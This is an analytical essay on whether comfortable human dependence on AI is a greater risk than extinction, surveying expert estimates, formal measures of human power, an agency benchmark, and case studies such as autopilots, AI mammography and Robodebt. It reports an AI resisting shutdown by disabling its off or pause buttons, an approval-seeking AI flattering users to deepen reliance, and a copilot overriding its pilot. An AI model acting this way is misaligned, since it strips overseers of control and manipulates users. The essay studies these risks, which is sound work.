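Dependence could be much harder to prevent politically than extinction, because fewer people would object to it. Hardly any voters want extinction, so a government that saw it coming would have public support for preventing it. But voters might welcome nearly every step towards dependence, because each would bring benefits such as shorter hospital queues or cheaper food.

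### The worse outcome and the greater risk

Extinction could be the worse outcome and still be the smaller risk, if dependence is much more likely. To use invented figures, suppose a future in which people flourish and govern themselves is worth 100, and extinction 0. Comfortable dependence is worth *v*, which depends on how much one values a cared-for but powerless life. Suppose also that extinction has a 5% probability and comfortable dependence 20%.

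The expected loss from each risk is its probability multiplied by the value people would lose. This is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for extinction and 0.20 × (100 − *v*) for dependence.

| Opinion of a cared-for but powerless life | *v* (invented) | Expected loss from dependence | Expected loss from extinction | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as good as self-rule | 95 | 1 | 5 | Extinction |
| Good, but with something important missing | 75 | 5 | 5 | Equal |
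| Half as good | 50 | 10 | 5 | Dependence |
| Hardly better than no future | 5 | 19 | 5 | Dependence |
| Worse than no future | −20 | 24 | 5 | Dependence |

The ranking changes at *v* = 75, or more generally at 100 × (1 − *e*/*d*), where *e* is the probability of extinction and *d* the probability of dependence. If dependence is no more likely than extinction, extinction is the greater risk for anyone who thinks that dependents' lives are worth living. Only someone in the last row thinks dependence is worse than extinction. Someone who sets *v* at 50 much prefers dependence to extinction, but has reason to worry more about dependence because it is more likely.

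People disagree about *v* partly because they disagree about the value of autonomy, but the number of people who will ever live may matter even more. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, it could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives, or 10¹⁸ years of life at a hundred years each. He also estimated that humans who spread through the reachable universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. Someone who adds up years of happy life would therefore regard a comfortable human reservation on Earth as almost as bad as extinction, because it would contain only one ten-million-billionth of the possible total. The same person would be delighted if the machines filled the galaxies with happy dependents, because who is in charge doesn't affect the sum.

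### How dependence could lead to extinction

The example treats dependence and extinction as separate outcomes, but dependents survive only while the machines continue to look after them. This might take very little of the machines' resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so a machine civilisation that used all the rest could spare the planet and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky rejected this argument in a 2024 essay. He pointed out that a man with $170 billion will not give a stranger $77 just because it is as small a share of his wealth as Earth's share of sunlight.

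Yudkowsky was writing about machines that care nothing for people. Machines that kept people in comfort would presumably care at least a little, and people would then need that care to last. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. For dependent humans to last that long, the chance that the machines would stop caring and people would die out would have to be about one in a million each year.

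Dependence also makes a harmful system harder to switch off safely. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an off switch works if people can notice the danger in time, find the machines responsible, and stop them without creating a greater hazard. The last condition fails if people have no other way to provide the service, as with the town council and its trams. Extra copies of the system can keep services going during a shutdown, but they also give a dangerous process more places to keep running.

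Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system running a country's food and transport would kill a million people if it turned against them. While people can still manage without it, shutting it down would cause 1,000 deaths. A government that wants to save as many lives as possible should switch it off if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.1%, because 0.1% of a million is 1,000. After fifty years of dependence, a shutdown would kill 200,000 people, so the same government should act only if it thinks the chance is above 20%. It would be right to leave the system running even at a 10% chance of a million deaths. A hostile machine could be much less careful about hiding its intentions than before, and the officials judging it would probably understand it less well than earlier officials did.

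This changes which of the two risks is greater. If dependence has a one-in-four chance of ending in extinction before people have enjoyed much of it, someone who values lasting dependence at 90 should value dependence with that risk at only about 68. That is below 75, so even someone who thinks dependents live nearly as well as free people should consider dependence the greater risk.

### Dependence as protection

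Supporters of machine rule can reply that a powerful guardian would also prevent extinction from other causes. Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity had about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. Bostrom concluded in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if some discovery made mass destruction cheap and easy, only extremely effective policing and global governance might save civilisation. A benevolent superintelligence could presumably provide both.

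If the risk of extinction is high enough, even permanent dependence could be the right choice. Someone who values dependence at 60, on a scale where extinction is 0 and self-rule is 100, should choose it over a gamble between the other two if the chance of extinction is more than 40%.

Dependence, unlike extinction, could also end in self-rule. The machines might keep everyone safe through a dangerous century, teach them what they had forgotten and then give back control. If *q* is the chance that dependence ends in extinction and *r* the chance that it ends in self-rule, the value of dependence is roughly (1 − *q* − *r*) × *v* + 100*r*. For someone who sets *v* at 60, a 5% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of self-rule make dependence worth 77, so extinction remains the greater risk. With a 25% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of self-rule, dependence is worth only 49 and becomes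 the greater risk. Two people who agree on the value of a powerless life can therefore rank the risks differently because one trusts the machines more.

However, time is useful to people only if they can decide what to do with it. If only the machines can decide when their guardianship ends, it may never end. If people can end it themselves, they have not lost control for good and are more like a patient who agrees to an anaesthetic.

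### What experts expect

Few researchers have estimated the probabilities of the two outcomes separately. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked on AI safety for the US government, did so in a 2023 blog post. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI able to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within the same period. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, so he expected most people to survive in about half of takeovers. He warned that these numbers were rough. Not all the survivors he had in mind would be comfortable.

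A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers loss of human agency as one of 24 risks from AI. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers (the Delphi method). They estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

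The experts rated loss of human agency as less severe than five other risks: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. It was also outside the top five when each expert chose up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts chose. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from loss of agency at between 5% and 10% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Even with these precautions, they put the chance above 10% for each of five other risks, including the centralisation of power and unemployment with greater inequality.

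These results are weak evidence about comfortable dependence. The survey's definition of lost agency covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled", whether or not they could recover. The experts also had different harms in mind. One cited suicides among people who relied on AI for emotional support, while another gave a 10% chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment and value lock-in. Some of what other writers call disempowerment also falls under the centralisation of power, which the experts ranked near the top.

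The survey also can't show whether the experts consider dependence as bad as extinction, because its highest level of harm includes a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence and permanent authoritarian rule without ranking them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They also note that experts may picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, and that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

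A five-year horizon suits cyberattacks better than a loss of control that might take decades. One expert still chose loss of agency as a top concern because people would probably neglect it until 2030, even though "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might lie in the years before then. This expert feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could no longer turn them off to find out what had gone wrong.

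## Measuring how much power people keep

Experts who estimate the harm from a loss of human agency have no agreed unit for measuring it. Several researchers have tried to provide one by proposing formulas for power. A good measure would detect a loss of power even when the person losing it, like the woman in the warm flat, doesn't complain.

### Counting outcomes

The oldest of these measures is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a single goal that would suit any artificial agent, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. In an introduction also called *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

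Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry into her future situation. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The formula is:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is her present situation, *A* is the action or series of actions she takes, and *S*′ is the situation she observes afterwards. *I* is mutual information, which is how much someone who saw only *S*′ would learn about *A*. "Max" means the highest value of *I* across all the ways she could choose among her actions, including at random.

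Mutual information is the difference between two uncertainties, *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*). *H*(*S*′) is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know what she did, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is how uncertain it is to someone who does. In a fully predictable world *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is zero, so mutual information equals *H*(*S*′). It is greatest when she makes all *N* outcomes within her reach equally likely, and it then equals log₂ *N*. In such a world, someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of eight.

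Unreliable actions add less empowerment. A switch that turns a lamp on or off gives a person 1 bit of empowerment if it always works, about 0.53 bits if it does the opposite 10% of the time, and none if the lamp goes on and off at random whatever she does. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

Suppose a woman living alone can bring about any of 16 outcomes, which gives her 4 bits of power. If she lives with a strict caretaker who allows her only four outcomes, she has 2 bits. A generous caretaker offers her 64 outcomes but can refuse any of them. As long as this caretaker always says yes, she has 6 bits, more than when she lived alone.

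The formula treats the caretaker as part of her surroundings, so only its actual behaviour affects the result. If the caretaker refused half her requests at random, her empowerment would fall to 3 bits, and if it refused them all, to zero. But a power to refuse that the caretaker never uses doesn't change the figure, even though Pettit counts such unused power as domination. The slave with a kindly master in his example would score as high as a free man with the same choices.

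One could instead count the outcomes she can guarantee whatever the caretaker does. If she can leave and live as she did before, she still has 16, and anything the caretaker offers is extra. If she has forgotten how to live alone, the outcome depends entirely on the caretaker, and she has 0 bits. Her empowerment is 6 bits in both cases, so the formula also fails to measure enfeeblement.

### Choices that do not matter

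Empowerment gives trivial outcomes the same weight as important ones. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) imagine a person who might have any of four goals and an assistant that decides which of her controls work. The assistant could block all four goals and leave her a board of seven switches. In each of three steps, she could flip one switch or none. That gives her eight options (3 bits) per step, or 9 bits in total. Or the assistant could disable the switches and let her reach any one of the four goals, at any of the three steps or not at all. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, even though they wouldn't help her reach any goal she might have.

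Similarly, if the town council can choose among 512 colours for the tram shelters, it has 9 bits of empowerment. The power to open or shut the old road over the hill would add only 1 more bit.

Outcomes can also depend on what people want even when people don't get it. Suppose an engineer wires a lift so that the buttons for two floors are swapped. If passengers press the button for the floor they want, anyone who sees where they get out can tell where they meant to go, but none of them arrives there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the information that outcomes give about people's goals "goal revelation". In their example, a control that works 90% of the time and a cross-wired version of it both reveal 0.9 bits about a person's goal, but the person attains that goal 90% of the time with the first and never with the second.

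It has been proved that people who can attain a wide range of goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that high empowerment does not guarantee that they can attain their goals. This is a good reason to measure directly what people can attain.

### Assistants that raise empowerment

Empowerment is still attractive as an aim for AI, because an assistant can increase a person's empowerment without guessing what she wants. If heavy boxes block a corridor, a robot can clear a path without knowing where she wants to go.

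Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants in this way by adding the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. In one simulation, a person on a grid was surrounded by four blocks that she couldn't move but the assistant could. An assistant that tried to infer her goal, treating every square as a candidate, got her there in 50% of trials. Sometimes it pushed a block onto the goal, and she waited beside it. The assistant that raised her empowerment always succeeded, but took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.3 in the other assistant's successful trials. When there were only two candidate goals, one of them correct, inferring the goal was as reliable as raising her empowerment, and faster.

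Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so they used a rough substitute, the spread of the craft's final positions in ten random simulations. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that ignored empowerment. After the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked, participants did not report significantly more control over the craft with the empowerment copilot.

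When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. They attribute this to an excessive preference for stability, but landing also leaves the craft with fewer places it can go. A caretaker that maximised a person's options might likewise stop her from making choices that limit them, such as having a child or moving abroad for good.

### The ability to attain goals

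Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base their measure on goals. With their preferred setting, a person's power is:

*W* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

The sum runs over every goal *g* she might have, and *C*(*g*) is the probability that she would attain it if she tried, allowing for her own mistakes and other people's behaviour. If she can attain any one of *k* goals for certain, her power is log₂ *k*. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of attaining any one of four goals has 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

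This version handles the generous caretaker better than empowerment does. The AI assumes that people expect the worst from it unless it has bound itself to do better. A woman who expected the caretaker to refuse everything would have no reason to prefer one request to another. If she asked at random, her chance of achieving any particular goal would be 1 in 64 even if the caretaker granted every request, and her power would be log₂(64 × (1/64)²) = −6 bits. A binding promise to grant her requests would raise it to 6 bits, so an AI with the goal of increasing her power would have a strong reason to make one.

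But this works only while people distrust the AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a later version that lets designers supply their own model of human behaviour, including how people have adapted to the AI's past actions. A woman who had learned over the years that the caretaker always agreed would ask for what she wanted and have 6 bits without any promise.

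Heitzig and Potham combine many people's power into one measure that gives most weight to those who have least. In their simplest setting, each person adds 1 divided by her effective number of goals to a total, which the AI tries to keep low. If two people have two options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with only one option, she alone adds 1, so no gain to the other can bring the total back down to 1. Under a stricter setting, even gains to a thousand other people could not make up for her loss.

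In a small simulated world, an AI trained on the 2025 version learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way, without knowing where she wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also expect such an AI to limit how many options it offers, because people choose badly when they have very many, and to ask for confirmation when a command might be a mistake.

How it responds to being switched off is more worrying. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if people rely heavily on that help. So the more people depended on such an AI, the more reason it would have to stop them from turning it off. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that reducing dependence would take an extra adjustment.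 Designers could make the AI assume a small, constant risk that it will start acting at random, or even trying to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to make sure people could manage without it.

### Losing power to advice

An AI that can only give advice could still take power from people if they lose the freedom to ignore it in practice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how this could happen. In its example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

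In the model, ε is the share of a person's actions that follow the AI's advice. After each message, ε becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the message encourages reliance. If η is 1% and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts by ignoring the AI will follow its advice in 63% of her actions after 100 messages.

Oberman's index of disempowerment is what she could have secured alone at the start minus what she can expect after the interaction, both judged by her original wishes. She can lose power in two ways. The first is displacement, a change for the worse in her situation. If she has sold her farm on the AI's advice, she can't live off the land even if she never listens to the AI again. The second is the advice channel. Because she habitually follows the AI's advice, she can be sure of less if that advice turns bad. The index then subtracts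 a credit if the AI treats her better than the worst it could have done.

| Invented figures | Value to her |
|---|---|
| What she could have secured alone at the start | 100 |
| What she could secure alone now, without the farm | 80 |
| What she can be sure of now, given her habit of following advice | 30 |
| What she can expect from the advice she actually gets | 75 |

She has lost 20 through displacement and 50 through the channel, and the AI's good advice counts as a credit of 45. Her disempowerment is therefore 20 + 50 − 45 = 25, which equals 100 − 75.

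An AI can encourage reliance without wanting power. Oberman assumes that the AI's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it approve of it more. In one example, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 units now, because it is slightly less useful, but the first such message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. If the AI values approval 5% less for each round of delay, flattery increases its total reward only when at least 15 rounds follow, so the best strategy includes flattery only in sessions of at least 16 rounds. With the same figures and no end to the relationship, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI would flatter the user for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time.

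A safety test in short conversations could miss this. So could a certificate that people ignored the AI at launch, because their reliance grows afterwards. A fixed limit on the AI's influence would restrict what people lose through the channel, and wiping its memory often enough would remove its incentive to flatter them, but neither measure would give the woman back her farm.

The model makes several strong assumptions. The person's wishes never change. On each occasion she either follows the AI's advice or does what she would have done without it, so she never uses the advice to make a better plan of her own. The AI can recommend anything she could do, and a single number describes how much she relies on it across all subjects. Most importantly for enfeeblement, her ability to manage alone never declines. Oberman acknowledges that unused skills fade and that neither safeguard would prevent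 this. His figures illustrate how reliance could grow but are not estimates of how fast it does.

### Testing the assistants people use

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour they think support human agency. One AI model wrote messages from imaginary users, 500 for each behaviour, and another marked the replies.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
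|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoids manipulating values | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourages learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
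| Keeps social boundaries | Asks the AI to be, for example, a boyfriend | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on leaving users' values alone, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. The latest models asked far more clarifying questions than earlier ones, but Anthropic's score for social boundaries fell from about 90% with its Claude 3.5 models to 12.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current assistants.

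People disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people marked some of the replies, the AI marker's scores agreed moderately well with their average, and better than the people's scores agreed with one another. An experienced user may also prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't show the gradual growth of reliance that Oberman describes.

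### What they would record for a contented dependent

The woman in the warm flat would do well on most of these measures.

| Measure | Likely result for her |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | High, if the machines grant a wide range of requests |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | High, if she can attain most of her possible goals |
| Oberman's index | Zero or negative, if she lives at least as well as she could have alone |
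| What she can be sure of, in Oberman's model | Very little, if she follows the machines in nearly everything |
| HumanAgencyBench | No score for her, and possibly a high one for her assistant |

Oberman gives an extreme example of a benevolent AI, which always recommends what the person would have done anyway. His index is then zero, however much she relies on the AI. But he points out that if she follows its advice 90% of the time, she can guarantee herself only a tenth of what she once could, because the AI could start recommending something else. Of the measures in the table, only this guarantee would clearly show that the AI dominates her.

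Her contentment may even be a response to high empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. People notice when their actions have no effect, but if a machine could refuse them and never does, there is nothing for them to notice.

Heitzig and Potham's measure would also barely register her loss of public influence, because it gives every goal equal weight. Suppose she could attain 1,000 different goals for certain, ten of which concerned how the region is run. Losing all ten would reduce her power by only 0.015 bits. Her actual loss would be even smaller, because one voter in a large democracy has almost no chance of reopening a road by herself. A measure of individual power can therefore hardly distinguish her town from a free one.

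In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest instead measuring what a group of people could attain if they pursued a goal together. In a working democracy, any group large enough to win an election could get the old road reopened, but in the woman's town the residents could not do so even if they all agreed.

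## How to tell benign automation from disempowerment

Ordinary questions about a particular system can reveal losses of power that the formulas miss, although there is no agreed list of questions. Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the field still needs a clear definition of gradual disempowerment. But the arguments about comfortable dependence suggest questions that a council, a regulator or a voter could ask today.

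### Seven questions

1. Could people stop using the system at a cost they could bear? This comes from the enfeeblement view and the doubt about Russell's off switch.
2. Does anyone still have the skill to do the work, or to check it? This also comes from the enfeeblement view, and from Bainbridge's plant operators.
3. Are there rival suppliers? This comes from the dispute over whether relying on AI is like earlier specialisation.
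4. Who sets the goals? This comes from the dispute over handover, where Alexander compares the state to a service provider.
5. Can the people a decision affects contest it and win? Defenders of self-rule ask this, because for Pettit it separates a tax office from a robber.
6. Would people still live well if the system's operator, or the system itself, stopped caring about them? This comes from the view that institutions serve people because they need them, and Pettit would ask it too.
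7. Did people form their wishes independently of the system? This comes from the case for self-rule, and in particular from Elster's fox.

The answers to these questions can only show whether people have lost power, not how well the system does its job. Someone who concludes that people have lost power may still think the loss is worth accepting.

### Six systems

The benefits office in this table uses AI to decide who receives welfare payments and who must repay them, under laws that an elected parliament passed. The legislature in the table consists of AIs that hold their seats by right and have written their country's laws for thirty years.

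| | Washing machine | Satellite navigation | Airline autopilot | AI-supported mammography | AI-run benefits office | AI legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people stop? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a flight | Yes, with more radiologists | The government could, claimants couldn't | No |
| Does anyone have the skill? | Yes | Yes, but fewer drivers | Yes, with required practice | Yes, for now | Some officials | Probably not |
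| Rival suppliers? | Many | Several | A few | Several | None for claimants | None |
| Who sets the goals? | The owner | The driver | The airline and crew | The health service | The government | The AIs |
| Can people contest and win? | Yes | Drivers can, residents may not | The crew can | Usually | On paper | Only if the AIs agree |
| Would people live well if nobody cared? | Yes | Mostly | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | No |
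| Independent wishes? | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful |

A washing machine easily counts as benign automation. Its maker may not care about the owner, but the owner can buy another brand and can see whether his shirts are clean. The only awkward question is whether the machine changes what people want. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines raised people's standards of cleanliness, so housewives saved less time than one might expect. If even a washing machine changes what people want, some influence of this kind is normal.

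For satellite navigation, the answers to these questions differ from person to person. A driver can ignore the app or install another one. People in a village that the app routes drivers through as a short cut can do neither, though they live with the traffic. They can only ask their council to close the road to through traffic. One should therefore ask the questions about everyone a system affects, including people who never chose to use it.

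### Pilots who have to practise

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Studies of accidents and incidents have identified fading manual skills as a weakness. The guidance says pilots must still be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight. It recommends that airlines permit and encourage hand flying on ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and leaves the decision to the captain.

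This guidance is optional for airlines, but eCFR's *Pilots*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, is binding. It requires pilots to train every 24 months in a full flight simulator, where they fly slowly by hand, fly without a reliable speed reading, and recover after the plane has tilted far out of its normal position.

Pilots' manual flying skills survive partly because a regulator makes airlines pay for them, but they may not survive well enough. Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, thinks automation is eroding them (*'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Rules written for autopilots may also fit newer systems badly, and the European regulator is moving towards AI-specific requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

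Pilots are unusually well-motivated supervisors because they are on the plane. If the airline stopped caring about its passengers, the crew would still want to land safely. An official who supervises a benefits system does not lose her own income when it makes a mistake.

### Radiologists who share the work

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that compared this with AI-supported reading. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. In the AI group, the system sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk image, and two read each high-risk one.

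Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Within two years, doctors diagnosed cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, which could be due to chance, but the researchers mainly wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly did, as the results are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

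The trial is good evidence that AI helps patients, but weaker evidence about who would be in control after decades of use. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers said the study does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one must still read the images. But the radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, so the trial can't show whether doctors who had trained with AI from the start could check it as well.

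Health services could stop using the AI, but this may become harder. In interim results, it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so going back would increase their workload by nearly 80%. Several countries already struggle to keep up double reading because they have too few experienced radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. If hospitals train fewer radiologists because AI has made up the shortage, then without anyone having decided it, a service that could give up the AI this year may be unable to in fifteen years.

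Changing supplier is easier. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, mentions several commercial systems. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares three approved systems on Norwegian screening data. They scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, a hospital can't trust a new system without people who are able to notice when it needs adjusting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites, the new cases differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold for raising an alarm had to be reset.

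### Claimants who won and changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a right of appeal can fail. It ran from 2015 to 2019, with a pause, and used simple arithmetic, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the government demanded money back unless they showed that their report was right.

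Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Each fortnight she truthfully reported that she was earning nothing. The scheme would have counted her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight of the year and treated all thirteen of her reports as false.

People could contest these debts, and many succeeded. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases, the appeals tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. An appeal by the department would have made the key rulings public, but it did not appeal and went on averaging. The manager of its appeals branch had not read an important ruling. She told an inquiry that her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023).

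Outside supervision failed too. The national ombudsman cleared the scheme in April 2017, but the anti-corruption commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation. Averaging continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke the law. By then the scheme had wrongly taken more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

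To pass the question about appeals, a system must therefore let people change the rule that harmed them as well as the decision in their own case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and a way to alert senior officials to important rulings. It also wanted departments to publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Publication would have exposed Robodebt's flaw, because the scheme simply divided annual income by 26 to estimate what people earned each fortnight. Publishing a large neural network would reveal much less, because even its makers can't fully follow its calculations.

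An AI could also improve the appeals process by reading 13,000 rulings in a day and telling the minister which rules kept leading to government losses. But some officials already knew about the legal problem, since one department had been advised before the scheme began that averaging might be unlawful. Better information would have helped only if officials had wanted to act on it.

A country can keep control of a system that leaves its poorest citizens with very little power, as Australia did with Robodebt. The government eventually cancelled the debts and returned the money, though it later accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before a court found it unlawful.

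### Electricity, kings and contented voters

A modern city could not give up electricity without intolerable hardship for its residents, yet few people call this disempowerment. The residents can replace the company that runs the grid, or change its prices and rules, without losing electricity. It therefore matters less whether people could live without a service than whether they could replace whoever runs it and still have the service.

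Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about reversibility. In their account, people who delegate decisions to machines have not permanently lost power if they keep effective decision rights, alternatives, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, even if they don't supervise every action or understand every component. They also separate the influence people have now from their chance of keeping or regaining it. A city under a month of martial law has little influence now but an excellent chance of getting it back. A city that still overrules its machines but has stopped training engineers has influence now and a poor chance of keeping it.

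But reversibility can't settle every case. A country under foreign occupation for five years is disempowered during that time, even if it is later liberated. Often the best evidence that a loss is permanent is that going back gets harder every year, as it may with mammography.

The subjects of an absolute hereditary monarch are disempowered, and they fail several of the questions even though no machine is involved. They can't choose a rival king, and their schooling may have taught them to want the one they have. He sets the goals, and his judges can reject any appeal. Anyone who wants to know what a machine has changed must therefore compare the answers before and after it arrived. An AI-run benefits office that replaced corrupt officials, for example, might improve most of the answers.

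The monarch's subjects still have two advantages over people under the AI legislature. They know how to run the country without him, and he needs their work and military service.

Suppose a contented population votes every four years on the goals its machines should pursue. The machines draft the options and advise each voter, and the option they recommend always wins. The voters formally set the goals. To check whether they do in practice, one could look for a case where voters rejected the machines' advice and the machines carried out the voters' choice. But if the advice is excellent, there may be no such case, and Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself.

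The town council could learn more from a deliberate trial, such as ordering the old road over the hill reopened for a month, against the machine's advice, to see whether it opens. If the road stayed shut, the councillors would know that they could not overrule the machine. If it opened, the trial would not be conclusive, because a machine that wanted to keep power might let the council have its road and refuse something bigger.

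### Which questions do the real work

The question of what would happen if nobody cared is the most central, but it is hard to answer directly because it concerns something that has not happened. The answer depends on what leverage people would have over an uncaring operator, which can come from the ability to leave, skill, rival suppliers or appeals. Because these can partly replace one another, failing the question about one of them seldom settles whether people have been disempowered. For example, people can do without a tribunal for washing machines because they can buy a different one, and without a choice of supreme courts if the one they have can overrule the government.

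Skill is the hardest to replace. If nobody can tell good work from bad, people won't know when to appeal, change supplier or stop. Anyone can tell whether a shirt is clean, but judging a mammogram takes training, and perhaps nobody could judge a tax code written by a superintelligence. When work is this hard to judge, the ability to check it is close to necessary. An independent AI could do some of the checking, but people would then need grounds for trusting that AI. The ability to do the work matters less, as long as someone or something else could take over.

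People who would live well even under an operator that didn't care about them may still have no power. A farmer who cares nothing for his horse still feeds it because he needs it to pull the plough, but the horse has no say in where it goes. The questions about goals and appeals are needed to distinguish people who have a say from people who are looked after only because they are useful. Passengers on a long flight fail nearly all the questions until they land, but this isn't a worrying kind of disempowerment, because it is brief and they agreed to it.

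No single question on the list is therefore sufficient, and most are not necessary. The best short substitute for the list is to ask whether the people affected could together overrule or replace the system and still live decently. To do this, they need authority, access to enough skill to know when to use that authority, and something to put in the system's place. The AI legislature clearly fails this test, and the electricity grid passes. The benefits office passes for voters, who can change the government, but hardly for claimants, who are a small minority of voters.

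Asking this question can still lead to the wrong answer if a system has shaped people's wishes so thoroughly that they would never think of overruling it. But asking directly whether their wishes are independent is risky, because nobody forms wishes independently of their surroundings, and a government that could declare its citizens' wishes inauthentic would have an excuse to ignore them. Doubt about whether wishes are independent is a better reason to distrust satisfaction surveys than to overrule the people who answer them.

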